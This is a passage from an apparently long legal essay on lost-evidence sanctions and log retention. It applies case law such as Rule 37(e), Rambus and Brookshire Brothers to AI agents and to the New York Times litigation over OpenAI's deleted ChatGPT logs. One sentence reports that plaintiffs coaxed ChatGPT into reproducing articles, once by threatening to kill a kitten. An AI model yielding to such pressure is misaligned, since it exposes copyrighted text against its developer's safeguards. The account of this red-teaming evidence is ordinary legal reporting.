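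DeGeorge asked the trial judge to tell the jury to presume that the missing emails would have disproved Residential Funding's case. The judge refused, finding neither bad faith nor gross negligence, and the jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million. The appeal court ordered the judge to reconsider. It held that ordinary negligence could be enough, because "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". In this view, the inference makes the party that caused the uncertainty bear its consequences, and isn't meant as a punishment.

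Under that standard, the seller that forgot its deletion setting would have been at real risk. The 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) removed that risk for electronic information by requiring intent to deprive. The Civil Rules Advisory Committee had been working on the problem since a 2010 conference at Duke University, where lawyers complained that fear of sanctions was making companies keep far too much information.

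The committee also objected on logical grounds to inferring that carelessly lost evidence was bad for the party that lost it. People who destroy evidence to keep it out of court probably do so because it would hurt them, so the inference is reasonable in their case. Careless people would have lost the evidence whatever it contained. It might even have helped them, in which case the inference could tip the trial in a way that the evidence itself never would have.

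This reasoning fits automatic deletion well. A 180-day timer deletes logs whatever they contain, so the loss of the payment log is no evidence that the agent ignored a warning. But the objection doesn't fully answer Cabranes's argument, which was about who should bear the risk and did not depend on what the evidence probably contained. If the claimant has the burden of proof and the court refuses the inference, the claimant bears the loss from somebody else's mistake. The committee left judges free to cure prejudice in other ways, which makes the disputes over how to prove prejudice much more important.

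The amendment covers only electronic information. The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) confirmed that the negligence standard no longer applies to electronic evidence in the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but left it in place for other evidence. In those courts, if an agent controlled a warehouse machine that injured someone, careless loss of the machine could therefore support an adverse inference, but careless loss of its log could not.

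### How judges infer intent from automatic deletion

*Hoffer* itself concerned a taser that kept its own log. Richard Hoffer sued police officers over an arrest in which he was tased. Officer Goff testified to using the taser twice, and that each use generated a video, but the device's log showed only one use at that time. Goff said the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that another officer held up a USB drive at the station and said it showed everything the police did and nothing Hoffer did.

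The trial judge was not convinced that a first video had ever existed, or that anyone had meant to destroy it, and refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction. The jury found for the officers, and the appeal court upheld the refusal. It held that a party need only prove intent to deprive on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, and that the judge may decide the question without the jury. Even a deliberate deletion justifies the instruction only if its purpose was to keep the evidence from the other side.

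Companies seldom admit to deleting logs to keep them from an opponent, so courts judge intent by the circumstances. Deleting data on a routine schedule in good faith counts against intent, as a court held in *Barnett v. Deere*. In *Brown Jordan v. Carmicle*, the court found intent where a man with long experience in IT had deleted a lot of data and could not credibly explain why.

The best-known finding of intent from automatic deletion is in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*, brought by the game company Epic, app users, developers and many US states. By default, Google's internal chat system deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned history on. Google sent employees a litigation hold but did not change this default. At a hearing in January 2023, Judge Donato said that Google had "left the preservation of chats to the discretion of each individual" and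 had never monitored what employees did, according to the transcript that Edelman published.

Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule does not require perfection. In March 2023 Donato found that Google had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of the chats. It could have switched the history on for everyone under the hold but chose not to, and internal messages showed employees steering sensitive subjects away from chats that would be saved. Donato refused to decide the case against Google on this ground alone, but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs over the issue. At Epic's trial that December, he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and they found for Epic. In a post-trial order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) described Google's failure to preserve the chats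 as willful.

A default setting became evidence of intent because of what Google did after the lawsuit began. Other judges have treated the same setting less severely. In the US government's case over Google's search engine, Judge Mehta criticised the practice in 2024 but imposed no sanction, because a sanction would not have changed the finding that Google had broken the law.

A claimant in a dispute over lost agent logs would look for similar facts. A court could reasonably infer intent if the seller's engineers warned that the payment log would expire on day 180 and a manager decided to let it expire, or if the seller saved the sessions that helped its defence and let the others expire. On the original facts, an email to staff and a forgotten setting look like carelessness, and a court would probably order only curative measures.

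AI agents may make it harder to decide whose intent counts. Courts attribute to a company the intent of employees acting within their jobs, as one did over deleted text messages in *First Financial Security v. Freedom Equity Group*, but no court seems to have done the same with an AI agent. If an agent deletes old session files because someone asked it to free up disk space, the obvious fault is negligence by the people who left it with permission to delete them.

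If the claimant proves intent, it matters much less that the contents of the lost logs are unknown. The Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* interprets the rule as allowing severe sanctions without separate proof of prejudice, and a New York federal court in *Adler v. Sonotec US Inc* (2025) also treated intent as a question to consider "regardless of prejudice". *Amended Rule 37(e)* is a little more cautious and treats intent as creating a rebuttable inference of prejudice. Under either reading, a claimant who proves intent no longer has to reconstruct the log.

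Courts have so far decided too few cases about AI records to show how judges will apply this test, though a motion for sanctions against OpenAI is pending.

### State courts

Rule 37(e) does not bind state courts, including the California court hearing the coordinated ChatGPT cases. New York's rule is more favorable to claimants. According to the New York Appellate Digest's *Sanctions for Negligent Spoliation of Evidence Require a Showing of the Relevance*, the state's highest court has held that negligent loss of electronic evidence can justify an adverse inference instruction if the party requesting it shows that the evidence was relevant. Relevance is presumed only if the destruction was deliberate.

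A New York appeal court used this flexibility in November 2025, in a contract case in which emails had been lost. According to *Defendants in This Breach of Contract Action Should Have Been Sanctioned* (Freeman, 2025), the court refused to strike out the defendants' answer, which would have left them without a defence, but held that the plaintiffs were entitled to an adverse inference instruction.

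The building firm might therefore get an instruction in a state court in Manhattan that it could not get in the federal court nearby. If the seller is from another state, it can usually move a large enough claim to federal court, where Rule 37(e) overrides the state's standard for these sanctions.

Texas courts aim for a proportionate penalty, weighing how blameworthy the party was and how much the loss hurt the other side. In *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), a customer had slipped in a grocery store whose cameras recorded over their footage after about 30 days. The store saved about eight minutes around the fall and let the rest be recorded over, including footage that might have shown how long the spill had been there. The jury heard about the missing footage, was told it could hold the loss against the store, and awarded the customer more than $1 million. The Texas Supreme Court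 threw out the award because there was no evidence that the store had meant to conceal anything.

The Texas court kept a narrow exception for negligence that leaves the other side with no meaningful way to present its case. Negligently losing an agent's log might occasionally qualify, if nothing else recorded what the agent did. The invoice case probably would not, because the bank records and the fraudster's email survive.

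California's discovery statute protects parties that lose electronic data through the routine, good-faith operation of a system. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), an appeal court held that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors may draw an adverse inference if they find that a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence.

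A few states let the injured person sue over the lost evidence itself. Ohio allows this when someone wilfully destroys evidence to disrupt a case. California recognised a similar claim in 1984, but its Supreme Court abolished it in decisions from 1998 and 1999, largely because a jury could only guess whether the missing evidence would have changed the result.

Alabama's rule on lost evidence may be the most useful one for cases involving AI agents, because it covers companies outside the original lawsuit and requires only negligence. The claimant must prove that the company knew of the actual or possible lawsuit, that it had a duty to keep the evidence because of a promise, an agreement or a specific request, and that the evidence was vital to the claim. The court then presumes that the original claim would have succeeded unless the company shows otherwise. A letter asking an AI provider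 to save one identified session might therefore create a duty to keep it, even if the provider is not a party to the lawsuit.

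## Whether a short retention policy can itself be wrongful

When a 30-day window closes before the duty to preserve begins, the claimant can still attack an earlier decision, the choice of 30 days. For the building firm, the argument would go like this:

1. The seller knows that its agents sometimes pay the wrong people, and that customers often take months to notice and make a claim.
2. The seller knows that the activity log would be the best evidence in those claims.
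3. The seller could keep the logs for longer at a reasonable cost, but chooses 30 days anyway.
4. A company that knowingly lets evidence expire before the people it harms can ask for it should answer for the gap.

If all four are right, the seller should face an adverse inference or something similar, even though it deleted the log without knowing that this payment had gone wrong.

### Knowing that harm will happen, but not to whom

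The best support for the first premise is a case about a hunting rifle. In November 1982 Mike Lewy was unloading his Remington Model 700, which required moving the safety to the fire position. The rifle went off, and the bullet went through the ceiling and hit his mother, Evelyn, in the leg. Customers had complained to Remington about the same fault since the early 1970s, but Remington destroyed complaints and its reports on returned guns after three years if nobody had acted on them. The trial judge told the jury that it could hold missing evidence against the party that should have produced it, and the jury awarded Evelyn Lewy $20,000 plus $400,000 in punitive damages.

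Gibson (1988), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Missouri and six nearby states, could not tell from the record whether that instruction was right. The court sent the case back for a new trial, with factors for the judge to consider:

- whether the policy was reasonable for the type of document (three years might be enough for appointment books but too short for customer complaints);
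- whether people had filed related complaints or lawsuits, how often, and how serious they were;
- whether the company had adopted the policy in bad faith, for example to limit the evidence available to future plaintiffs.

Even under a reasonable policy, Gibson added, a company should keep documents if it "knew or should have known" that they would become material.

Remington's situation was close to the one in the first premise. Its safety committee had concluded that about 20,000 of some two million rifles might have a defect, though Remington disputed which defect the committee meant. The committee decided against a recall. Remington could therefore expect some rifles to misfire without knowing which owners would be hurt. Similarly, a seller that keeps receiving complaints about misdirected payments can expect its agents to misdirect more of them, without knowing who will be harmed.

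The same appeals court later retreated from *Lewy*. In November 1998 a Union Pacific train hit Frank Stevenson's car at a crossing in Arkansas, killing his wife and leaving him with no memory of the accident. The railroad taped conversations between its crews and dispatchers, but reused the tapes after 90 days. By the time Stevenson sued, ten months after the accident, the railroad had reused the tape.

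*Stevenson v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Hansen, 2004) held that when records are lost to a routine policy before a lawsuit, a judge cannot tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them unless something indicates an intent to suppress the truth. Negligence is not enough. The court still upheld the trial judge's finding that the railroad acted in bad faith when it lost a tape under such a policy, although it wrote that the case "tests the limits". The railroad knew that fatal collisions usually lead to lawsuits. Its claims representative had immediately asked the dispatch centre for the train orders and other records, but not for the tape. The railroad had also saved such tapes in other cases when they helped it.

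The trial judge found that the railroad had acted in bad faith by letting the 90-day period run after a fatal accident, but found nothing wrong with the period itself. The appeals court ordered a new trial partly because the judge had wrongly stopped the railroad from explaining its routine to the jury.

Less than six months later, the same court, the Eighth Circuit, reached the opposite result in another case about the same railroad's 90-day tapes. John Morris, who ran a wrecking company, suffered a brain injury when a train moved while he was inspecting a damaged trailer beside it. The trial judge told the jury it could hold the missing tape against the railroad, and the jury awarded Morris $8 million. Colloton (2004), in *Morris v. Union Pacific Railroad*, reversed the verdict because the judge had found that the railroad did not destroy the tape intentionally. This time the claims representative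 had not saved other dispatch centre records while failing to save the tape. He had not known how badly Morris was hurt, and thought that the railroad was not liable. Colloton treated *Lewy*'s "knew or should have known" standard as dicta, meaning remarks that the court did not need to decide the case, and noted that *Stevenson* had rejected it. In 2013 the Eighth Circuit still required findings of both intent and prejudice.

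Both Union Pacific cases began with an accident that the company knew about before the retention window closed. When a harm surfaces late, the company has no such warning. Suppose the seller's agents make a million payments a month and one in 100,000 eventually leads to a claim. The seller should expect ten claims from each month's payments, and can be more than 99.99% sure of at least one. But the chance that any particular log will be relevant to a claim is 0.001%. Whether a court finds that the seller foresaw litigation depends on whether it considers the month's logs together or each log separately.

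Courts usually look for something that points to a particular event or dispute before they find a duty to preserve evidence. Linn (2011), in *Micron Technology v. Rambus*, wrote that neither the mere existence of a potential claim nor "the distant possibility of litigation" triggers that duty. So even if the first premise is true, the seller may have no duty to keep this log.

### How short is too short

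The second premise is easier to defend. Hansen gave the voice tape special weight because it was the only recording made at the time, so it would always be highly relevant to a lawsuit over the accident. An agent's activity log is similar, because nothing else records what the agent read and wrote before it paid. Union Pacific also destroyed its track inspection records after a year. The court was more lenient about those because they would not have shown the state of the crossing on the day of the accident, and nobody had told the railroad that the track was in dispute. But the railroad could not keep destroying them once Stevenson had asked for them. A seller's monthly test reports on its agents would be more like the inspection records.

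The third premise concerns the length of the retention window. In *Brookshire Brothers, Ltd. v. Jerry Aldridge* (Lehrmann, 2014), the case about the grocery store's 30-day camera footage, Aldridge reported his injury five days after he fell and asked for the video six days after that. His lawyer did not ask for more footage until the following August. The Texas Supreme Court did not rule on whether the 30-day period was reasonable because Aldridge had not challenged it, but it warned that companies cannot "immunize themselves" by adopting unreasonably short retention periods.

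The court also addressed "willful blindness". Lehrmann wrote that somebody who controls an automatic deletion system and intentionally lets relevant information disappear "can hardly be said to have only negligently destroyed evidence". But the court found no evidence of that intent, partly because no employee had watched the deleted footage.

Three justices dissented in *Brookshire Brothers, Ltd. v. Jerry Aldridge*. Guzman (2014) pointed out that the manager who chose which eight minutes to save had spent 18 years in risk management and knew that slip-and-fall cases depend on what the staff knew about the spill. The store had also agreed, while the footage still existed, to pay for more medical care than it usually did. Guzman argued that if these facts were not even some evidence of willful blindness, the concept meant little. She warned that the ruling could give companies "a blueprint"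 for adopting a short retention policy and letting it delete the evidence.

The dissent also explains why a company might want to do this. A 2011 paper from Iron Mountain, a records management company, listed a lower chance of handing over incriminating evidence as one advantage of keeping less electronic material. *Lewy* illustrates this incentive, because the Lewys used gun reports that Remington had kept to show that other Model 700 rifles had misfired in the same way.

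By early 2015 the Texas court had reversed two more judgments because juries had received improper instructions about lost evidence. One case involved a bus whose cameras recorded over their footage every seven days.

Other courts also favour companies with ordinary schedules. According to Byte Back's *But Judge, the Dog Ate My Homework* (2015), many cases hold that a company may dispose of documents in good faith under an established schedule, and that a duty to preserve documents that arises later does not make the earlier disposal punishable. No court in the cases described here punished a company merely because its retention period was short.

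### Policies meant to defeat claims

The fourth premise treats knowingly letting evidence expire as a wrong. Whether courts agree depends mostly on why the company chose the policy.

The best-known defence of retention policies comes from a criminal case. In 2001, as the energy company Enron was collapsing, its auditor Arthur Andersen told employees to destroy documents under the firm's retention policy. A jury convicted the firm of persuading others to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not told the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. The prosecution also had to show that the firm had a particular official proceeding in mind, according to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*.

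The Court described retention policies as "common in business", even though companies create them partly to keep information from others, including the government. A manager who tells staff to follow a valid policy in ordinary circumstances does nothing wrong. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, because it means wanting fewer documents for others to read is not wrongful in itself.

But the decision was narrow. Mondaq's *Arthur Andersen's Victory* stresses that it concerned one faulty jury instruction about one statute and did not hold that the firm had behaved properly. By then, Congress had also passed a broader law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes it a crime to destroy records with intent to obstruct a federal matter, even one that is only contemplated.

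The Rambus cases show when a retention policy stops being ordinary. Rambus licensed designs for computer memory and believed its patents also covered a rival type of chip. In February 1998 its head of intellectual property, Joel Karp, met Dan Johnson, a litigation lawyer. Karp wanted Rambus to be "battle-ready" and proposed royalties so high that Johnson predicted a lawsuit. Johnson advised the company to adopt a document retention policy.

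Rambus listed the policy among its goals for patent litigation, and Karp presented it to employees on slides headed "BEFORE LITIGATION". According to Linn, Rambus cut the retention period for email backups to three months and erased all but one of 1,269 old tapes. The remaining tape held a document that helped Rambus prove the date of its invention. Karp also told employees to look for helpful documents to keep. At a "shredding party" in August 1999, Rambus destroyed at least 9,000 pounds of documents. Five months later, it sued its first target, the chip maker Hitachi.

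Two federal judges drew opposite conclusions from this history. A judge in California found in 2006 that Rambus had not contemplated litigation until its talks with Hitachi failed in late 1999 and that its retention policy was a permissible business decision. A judge in Delaware found that litigation was foreseeable by December 1998 and refused to let Rambus enforce its patents against Micron, another chip maker.

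In 2011 the appeals court for patent cases upheld the Delaware court's finding on foreseeability but asked for a fuller explanation of the penalty. It sent the California case back. It applied an objective test of whether a reasonable party in the same circumstances would have foreseen litigation. Crowell & Moring's *Rambus Redux* (2011) explains that a court can end a case over lost evidence only if it finds both bad faith and prejudice. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Rambus Inc* (2013) then found both, and the patents stayed unenforceable against Micron.

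Rambus lost because of what it destroyed after December 1998, by which time the Delaware judge found it had a duty to preserve evidence. It had erased the backup tapes that July and held its first "shred day" in September. The policy's purpose didn't make that earlier destruction spoliation, but it helped prove bad faith. According to Electronic Discovery Law's *On Remand, Court Finds Rambus Spoliation Was in Bad Faith* (2013), the judge held that bad faith and the duty to preserve are "not coterminous", and relied on Rambus's reason for adopting the policy.

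Rambus could also foresee a lawsuit more easily than most companies, because it was planning to bring one. The seller of a bookkeeping agent doesn't know who will sue it, or when.

### What is left after Rule 37(e)

All of these decisions except *Brookshire Brothers* come from federal courts, and all of them came before the 2015 version of Rule 37(e).

| Decision | Records and retention period | Electronic records in federal court now | State courts now |
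|---|---|---|---|
| *Lewy* (1988) | Complaints and gun reports, 3 years | An unreasonable policy can't justify an adverse inference by itself; the factors may help to show intent | Persuasive, not binding |
| *Stevenson* (2004) | Voice tapes, 90 days; track records, 1 year | Its intent requirement is close to the rule's; its way of inferring intent is still useful | Persuasive; the court said Arkansas law also required intent |
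| *Arthur Andersen* (2005) | Audit documents | Unaffected, since it interpreted a criminal statute | Persuasive on whether retention policies are ordinary |
| The Rambus cases (2011 to 2013) | Email backups, 3 months; paper, on "shred days" | The foreseeability test fits the rule; a policy's purpose is evidence of intent | Persuasive, not binding |
| *Brookshire Brothers* (2014) | Shop video, about 30 days | Doesn't apply | Binding in Texas |

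The building firm's argument has an early problem under Rule 37(e), because an unreasonably short retention window does not create a duty to preserve. Even if the firm can establish that duty, perhaps by showing that earlier complaints made its own claim foreseeable, it still needs evidence of intent to get an adverse inference.

The current rule protects automatic deletion less than the 2006 version did in one respect. The earlier rule shielded parties that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The current version, from 2015, has no such wording, so a company can't avoid sanctions merely by showing that it routinely deleted data on a timer.

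*Lewy* has more influence where Rule 37(e) does not apply. The older case law still governs paper records in federal court, which in the Eighth Circuit means *Lewy* as *Stevenson* narrowed it. State judges are free to go further. EDRM's *Felder Part 4 of 4*, on whether a 14-day policy of overwriting video was defensible, argues that *Lewy*'s main principle is still viable: a corporation "cannot blindly destroy documents" and then use its policy as a defense.

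### Three policies and the same missing log

Suppose three companies sell bookkeeping agents, and each has received dozens of complaints about misdirected payments, most of them more than a month after the payment. Each then has a customer that, like the building firm, discovers on day 120 that its agent paid a fraudster.

The first seller kept its software's default of deleting all logs after thirty days. That is fine for logs of drafting emails but hard to defend for logs of changes to bank details, for the same reason that appointment books differ from complaints in *Lewy*. The seller's complaint file shows that logs are usually deleted too soon, and the losses are large. But there is no sign of bad faith. A federal court would probably order nothing, or at most a measure to cure the prejudice. A Texas court would probably also refuse to tell the jury to hold the missing log against the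 seller. A state court that still accepts negligence as sufficient might be more receptive, but the firm would have to persuade it that the earlier complaints created a duty to keep this log.

The seller's position gets worse with time. In its first year, it can plausibly argue that it never thought about the retention window. If staff later report that most complaints arrive too late to investigate, and managers discuss the report but don't change the setting, the short window starts to look deliberate.

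**Thirty days, with a hold on any complaint.** The second seller saves the relevant logs as soon as a customer complains. The duty to preserve already requires something close to this, so a court would very probably find nothing wrong. The hold saves evidence in cases that surface within the month, but the building firm's log is still lost, as it would be under the first policy.

How much the seller saves matters. Aldridge asked for the footage of his fall, and the Texas court counted it in the store's favour that it had saved what he asked for. A customer who asks for the record of "the payment" may get the final tool call without the email search that came before it. It is safer to ask for the whole session, the agent's memory files and the approval screen. The seller should also keep logs whether or not they help it, because Union Pacific's habit of saving tapes that were useful to it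 counted against it in *Stevenson*.

**Zero data retention chosen after a warning from counsel.** The third seller's lawyer writes a memo saying that customers will sue over misdirected payments and that the logs will help them win. The seller then stops keeping logs and buys zero data retention from its model provider. If the memo gives the expected lawsuits as the reason for the change, the case begins to resemble Rambus. The memo might also come out in court. The Delaware judge ordered Rambus to hand over its communications with its lawyers about the policy because destroying the documents might have been a crime, and lawyer-client confidentiality doesn't protect advice that furthers a crime.

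Rambus, however, shredded documents it already had, whereas this seller arranges not to have any, and the duty to preserve does not generally oblige anyone to create a record. The building firm could reply that the prompts and tool calls existed while the agent was working, and that the seller chose to discard them. No court seems to have settled this point for AI agents.

The date and detail of the warning would probably decide the case. If the lawyer gave only a general warning that agents can make mistakes and customers can sue, as any lawyer would, such claims would be a distant possibility under Linn's opinion. If the lawyer instead named five customers who were preparing claims over the same fault, the seller had to save the records relevant to those claims, and switching off logging for those customers would be strong evidence that it intended to deprive them of the information. The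 building firm, which had not yet complained, would still have to show that its own claim was foreseeable.

### Privacy and hindsight

The seller's best reply is that deletion protects people. At a million payments a month, a two-year retention period means holding about 24 million payment logs, many with names, emails and bank details, to preserve the logs behind roughly 240 claims. A breach would expose 24 times as many logs as under a one-month period. In some places, privacy law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. A seller that can show, with documents written at the time, that it chose 30 days for these reasons has a good answer to any accusation of bad faith.

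Deletions also look suspect in hindsight. Once the building firm sues, the missing log seems important, but on day 30 it looked like all the others. Colloton warned that an adverse inference "brands one party as a bad actor" and invites jurors to guess what the missing evidence contained. If judges could find a retention period wrongful after the event, no seller would know whether 60, 180 or 500 days was safe, and cautious sellers would keep everything.

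The claimant's best reply is that the seller can protect privacy without keeping all logs for the same length of time. It could delete ordinary sessions after 30 days and keep only those in which the agent moved money or changed payment details. It could also restrict access to the logs it keeps. Anthropic already keeps some flagged chats for up to two years while deleting others within 30 days, so different periods for different risks are workable.

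The hindsight objection is weaker when the claimant relies on what the seller knew at the time. A complaint file that shows customers noticing losses after four or five months predates the deletion, and only the seller had it. Guzman objected that a company should not be able to "pre-select the evidence that will be available against it". When the seller's own agent made the disputed payment, the customer usually has no say in what is kept and may not know that the log exists.

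This reply strongly supports keeping high-risk logs for longer. It gives weaker support for punishing a seller that kept to 30 days, because a judge would still have to decide after the fact what the right number of days was.

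## The dispute over OpenAI's deleted ChatGPT logs

OpenAI is accused of losing evidence in the same New York copyright litigation in which Judge Wang excused the Times's loss of ChatExplorer logs. The dispute is the largest court fight so far over the routine deletion of AI logs.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023. Other publishers followed, including eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The news plaintiffs claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT passes copies on to users. ChatGPT may repeat text from its training, which the parties call regurgitation, or fetch an article from the web while composing an answer, which they call grounding. OpenAI says that its training was fair use and that ordinary people don't use ChatGPT to read the Times. The output logs, which record users' conversations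 with ChatGPT, could show how often it reproduces the plaintiffs' articles.

### Deletion after the lawsuit

Both sides agree that OpenAI went on deleting logs after the Times sued. In a June filing, OpenAI (2025) described its usual 30-day deletion periods as promises to its users. But on January 23, 2024, the Times had reminded OpenAI in writing that it had to preserve its models' output. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of its conversation data in the month after the suit, and say they took 11 months to learn of the deletions, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

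OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence began no later than the day the Times sued. The parties disagree about how much the duty covered, because nearly all ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with newspapers.

In January 2025 the plaintiffs asked Wang to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. At a hearing that month, Wang refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or make them anonymous. Wang asked OpenAI to explain "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

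By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would save those chats without an order, and the plaintiffs had submitted figures suggesting that it was deleting a large number of them. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order came 503 days after the Times sued and 120 days, or four 30-day deletion periods, after the plaintiffs asked for it. Logs on that schedule from the first year of the lawsuit had been deleted months earlier.

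OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the chats it kept were enough. Wang refused on May 16 because that argument assumed that deleted chats resemble retained ones. A user who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything, which would remove the chats that matter most to the case. Wang did not decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate, and invited both sides to suggest ways of testing whether deleted and retained chats differed.

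### OpenAI's privacy objections

OpenAI (2025) compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting email in case somebody had sent a copy of an article. It argued that people who use ChatGPT to plan household budgets or write wedding vows had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It cited *Riley v. California*, the 2014 decision in which the US Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone. It also quoted the Times's own editorials on people's right to control their data.

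OpenAI also argued that the plaintiffs were guessing. It said they had estimated that only 0.006% of the data might be relevant, and that even this was too high. It said that nobody else had tried to extract the plaintiffs' articles, and that the plaintiffs had to manipulate the model to do it, in one case by threatening to kill a kitten.

Wang told OpenAI that nobody would make the data public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Some ChatGPT users also asked Wang to withdraw the order. Wang rejected a motion from one of them, Aidan Hunt, according to TechRadar's *New judge's ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT chats one step closer to reality*.

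OpenAI then took its objection to Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation. Stein denied it on June 26, 2025, in a short order that relied on reasons given aloud in court, according to MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025). He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

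Stein's inference assumes only that some infringers delete their chats, though OpenAI was right that nobody had measured how many. But an order to preserve evidence shouldn't need much proof, because a company can later delete data it kept unnecessarily, while nobody can recover data that a court wrongly allowed it to delete. While the data is kept, users bear the risk that their deleted chats will leak.

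The order ran for 136 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* ended the duty to save new logs from September 26, 2025, and released OpenAI from keeping the saved logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to 89 web domains that the plaintiffs had identified, many of them obscure news sites. In May it had made a similar offer, to save the chats of particular users if the plaintiffs could show that those users were generating relevant output.

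### Sampling what survived and sampling what was deleted

Nobody can read tens of billions of chats, so the parties argued over samples. A sample of the chats that OpenAI kept can help decide the copyright claims, because it gives an estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles in those chats. But however large the sample is, it can't show whether the deleted chats contained more copying. The sample that the court eventually ordered left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business customers' logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

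Finding out what deletion removes requires saving chats that the company would normally delete and comparing them with the chats it keeps. In May 2025 OpenAI offered the plaintiffs two random samples, one drawn from the chats it ordinarily kept and the other from those chats plus the ones it would ordinarily delete. It wanted the plaintiffs to join it in asking Wang to lift the preservation order, but they rejected the proposal.

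Mixing the chats would have made a difference much harder to detect. Suppose that users mark 10% of chats for deletion, that 0.006% of the retained chats contain news text, and that the rate among the deleted ones is twice as high, at 0.012%. The rate in the mixed sample would then be

0.9 × 0.006% + 0.1 × 0.012% = 0.0066%

To distinguish 0.0066% from 0.006% by two standard deviations, the experts would need about 14 million chats in each sample. Comparing retained chats directly with deleted ones would require only about 200,000 per sample.

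Either test would use chats from 2025, since the older deleted ones no longer exist. MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* reports the plaintiffs' claim that, after they sued, OpenAI added filters that make their articles harder to extract. If so, finding no difference in 2025 would be weak evidence about the chats that users deleted in early 2024.

The court ordered a test. OpenAI searched what it calls its 30-day tables, where it keeps recent logs in searchable form before it compresses or deletes them. The results are blacked out in the public version of the plaintiffs' account.

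### The orders to produce 20 million and 88 million logs

The plaintiffs first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and the plaintiffs accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample, and in November Wang ordered it to do so.

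OpenAI objected again, citing the privacy of users outside the lawsuit. In a November 12 letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called this objection "simply a pretext". Wang wrote that if OpenAI had never intended to produce all 20 million logs, it should not have spent time and money de-identifying them.

Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein held that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, given the smaller sample, the removal of users' identities and a protective order restricting use of the data. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest in ChatGPT conversations weaker because users disclose them to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI retains them in the normal course of business. The second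 reason applies less well to the deleted chats, which OpenAI kept longer only because the court had ordered it to.

OpenAI delivered the 20 million logs on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the result "unusable". According to the plaintiffs, a version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

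In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The figure matches the combined size of two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that the plaintiffs say OpenAI had already de-identified for its own research. They say OpenAI had the larger one by June 2023, six months before the Times sued. These logs apparently survived because OpenAI's engineers needed them for tests.

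The collections, however, contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched material from the web. Records of these fetches are the part of a chat log most like an agent's tool calls, and the plaintiffs say the sample of 20 million logs is still their main source for them.

### The motion for sanctions

On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked Wang to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company did the following:

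- It compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable.
- It destroyed billions of chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save.
- It destroyed almost all its API logs.
- It let more than a million of the 20 million selected logs disappear after Wang's preservation order, and replaced them with others.

OpenAI also replaced 731,402 logs in the sample because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs say the deletions and replacements amount to 10% of the sample, but their figures come to just under 9%.

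The plaintiffs also say, based on the testimony of OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, that OpenAI considered complying with the preservation order, decided that it would be difficult and took no steps. The claim that it took no steps seems too broad, because a stipulation that the plaintiffs' own lawyers agreed to in October 2025 refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. However, the tables may not have covered the logs that the parties later picked for the sample. Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

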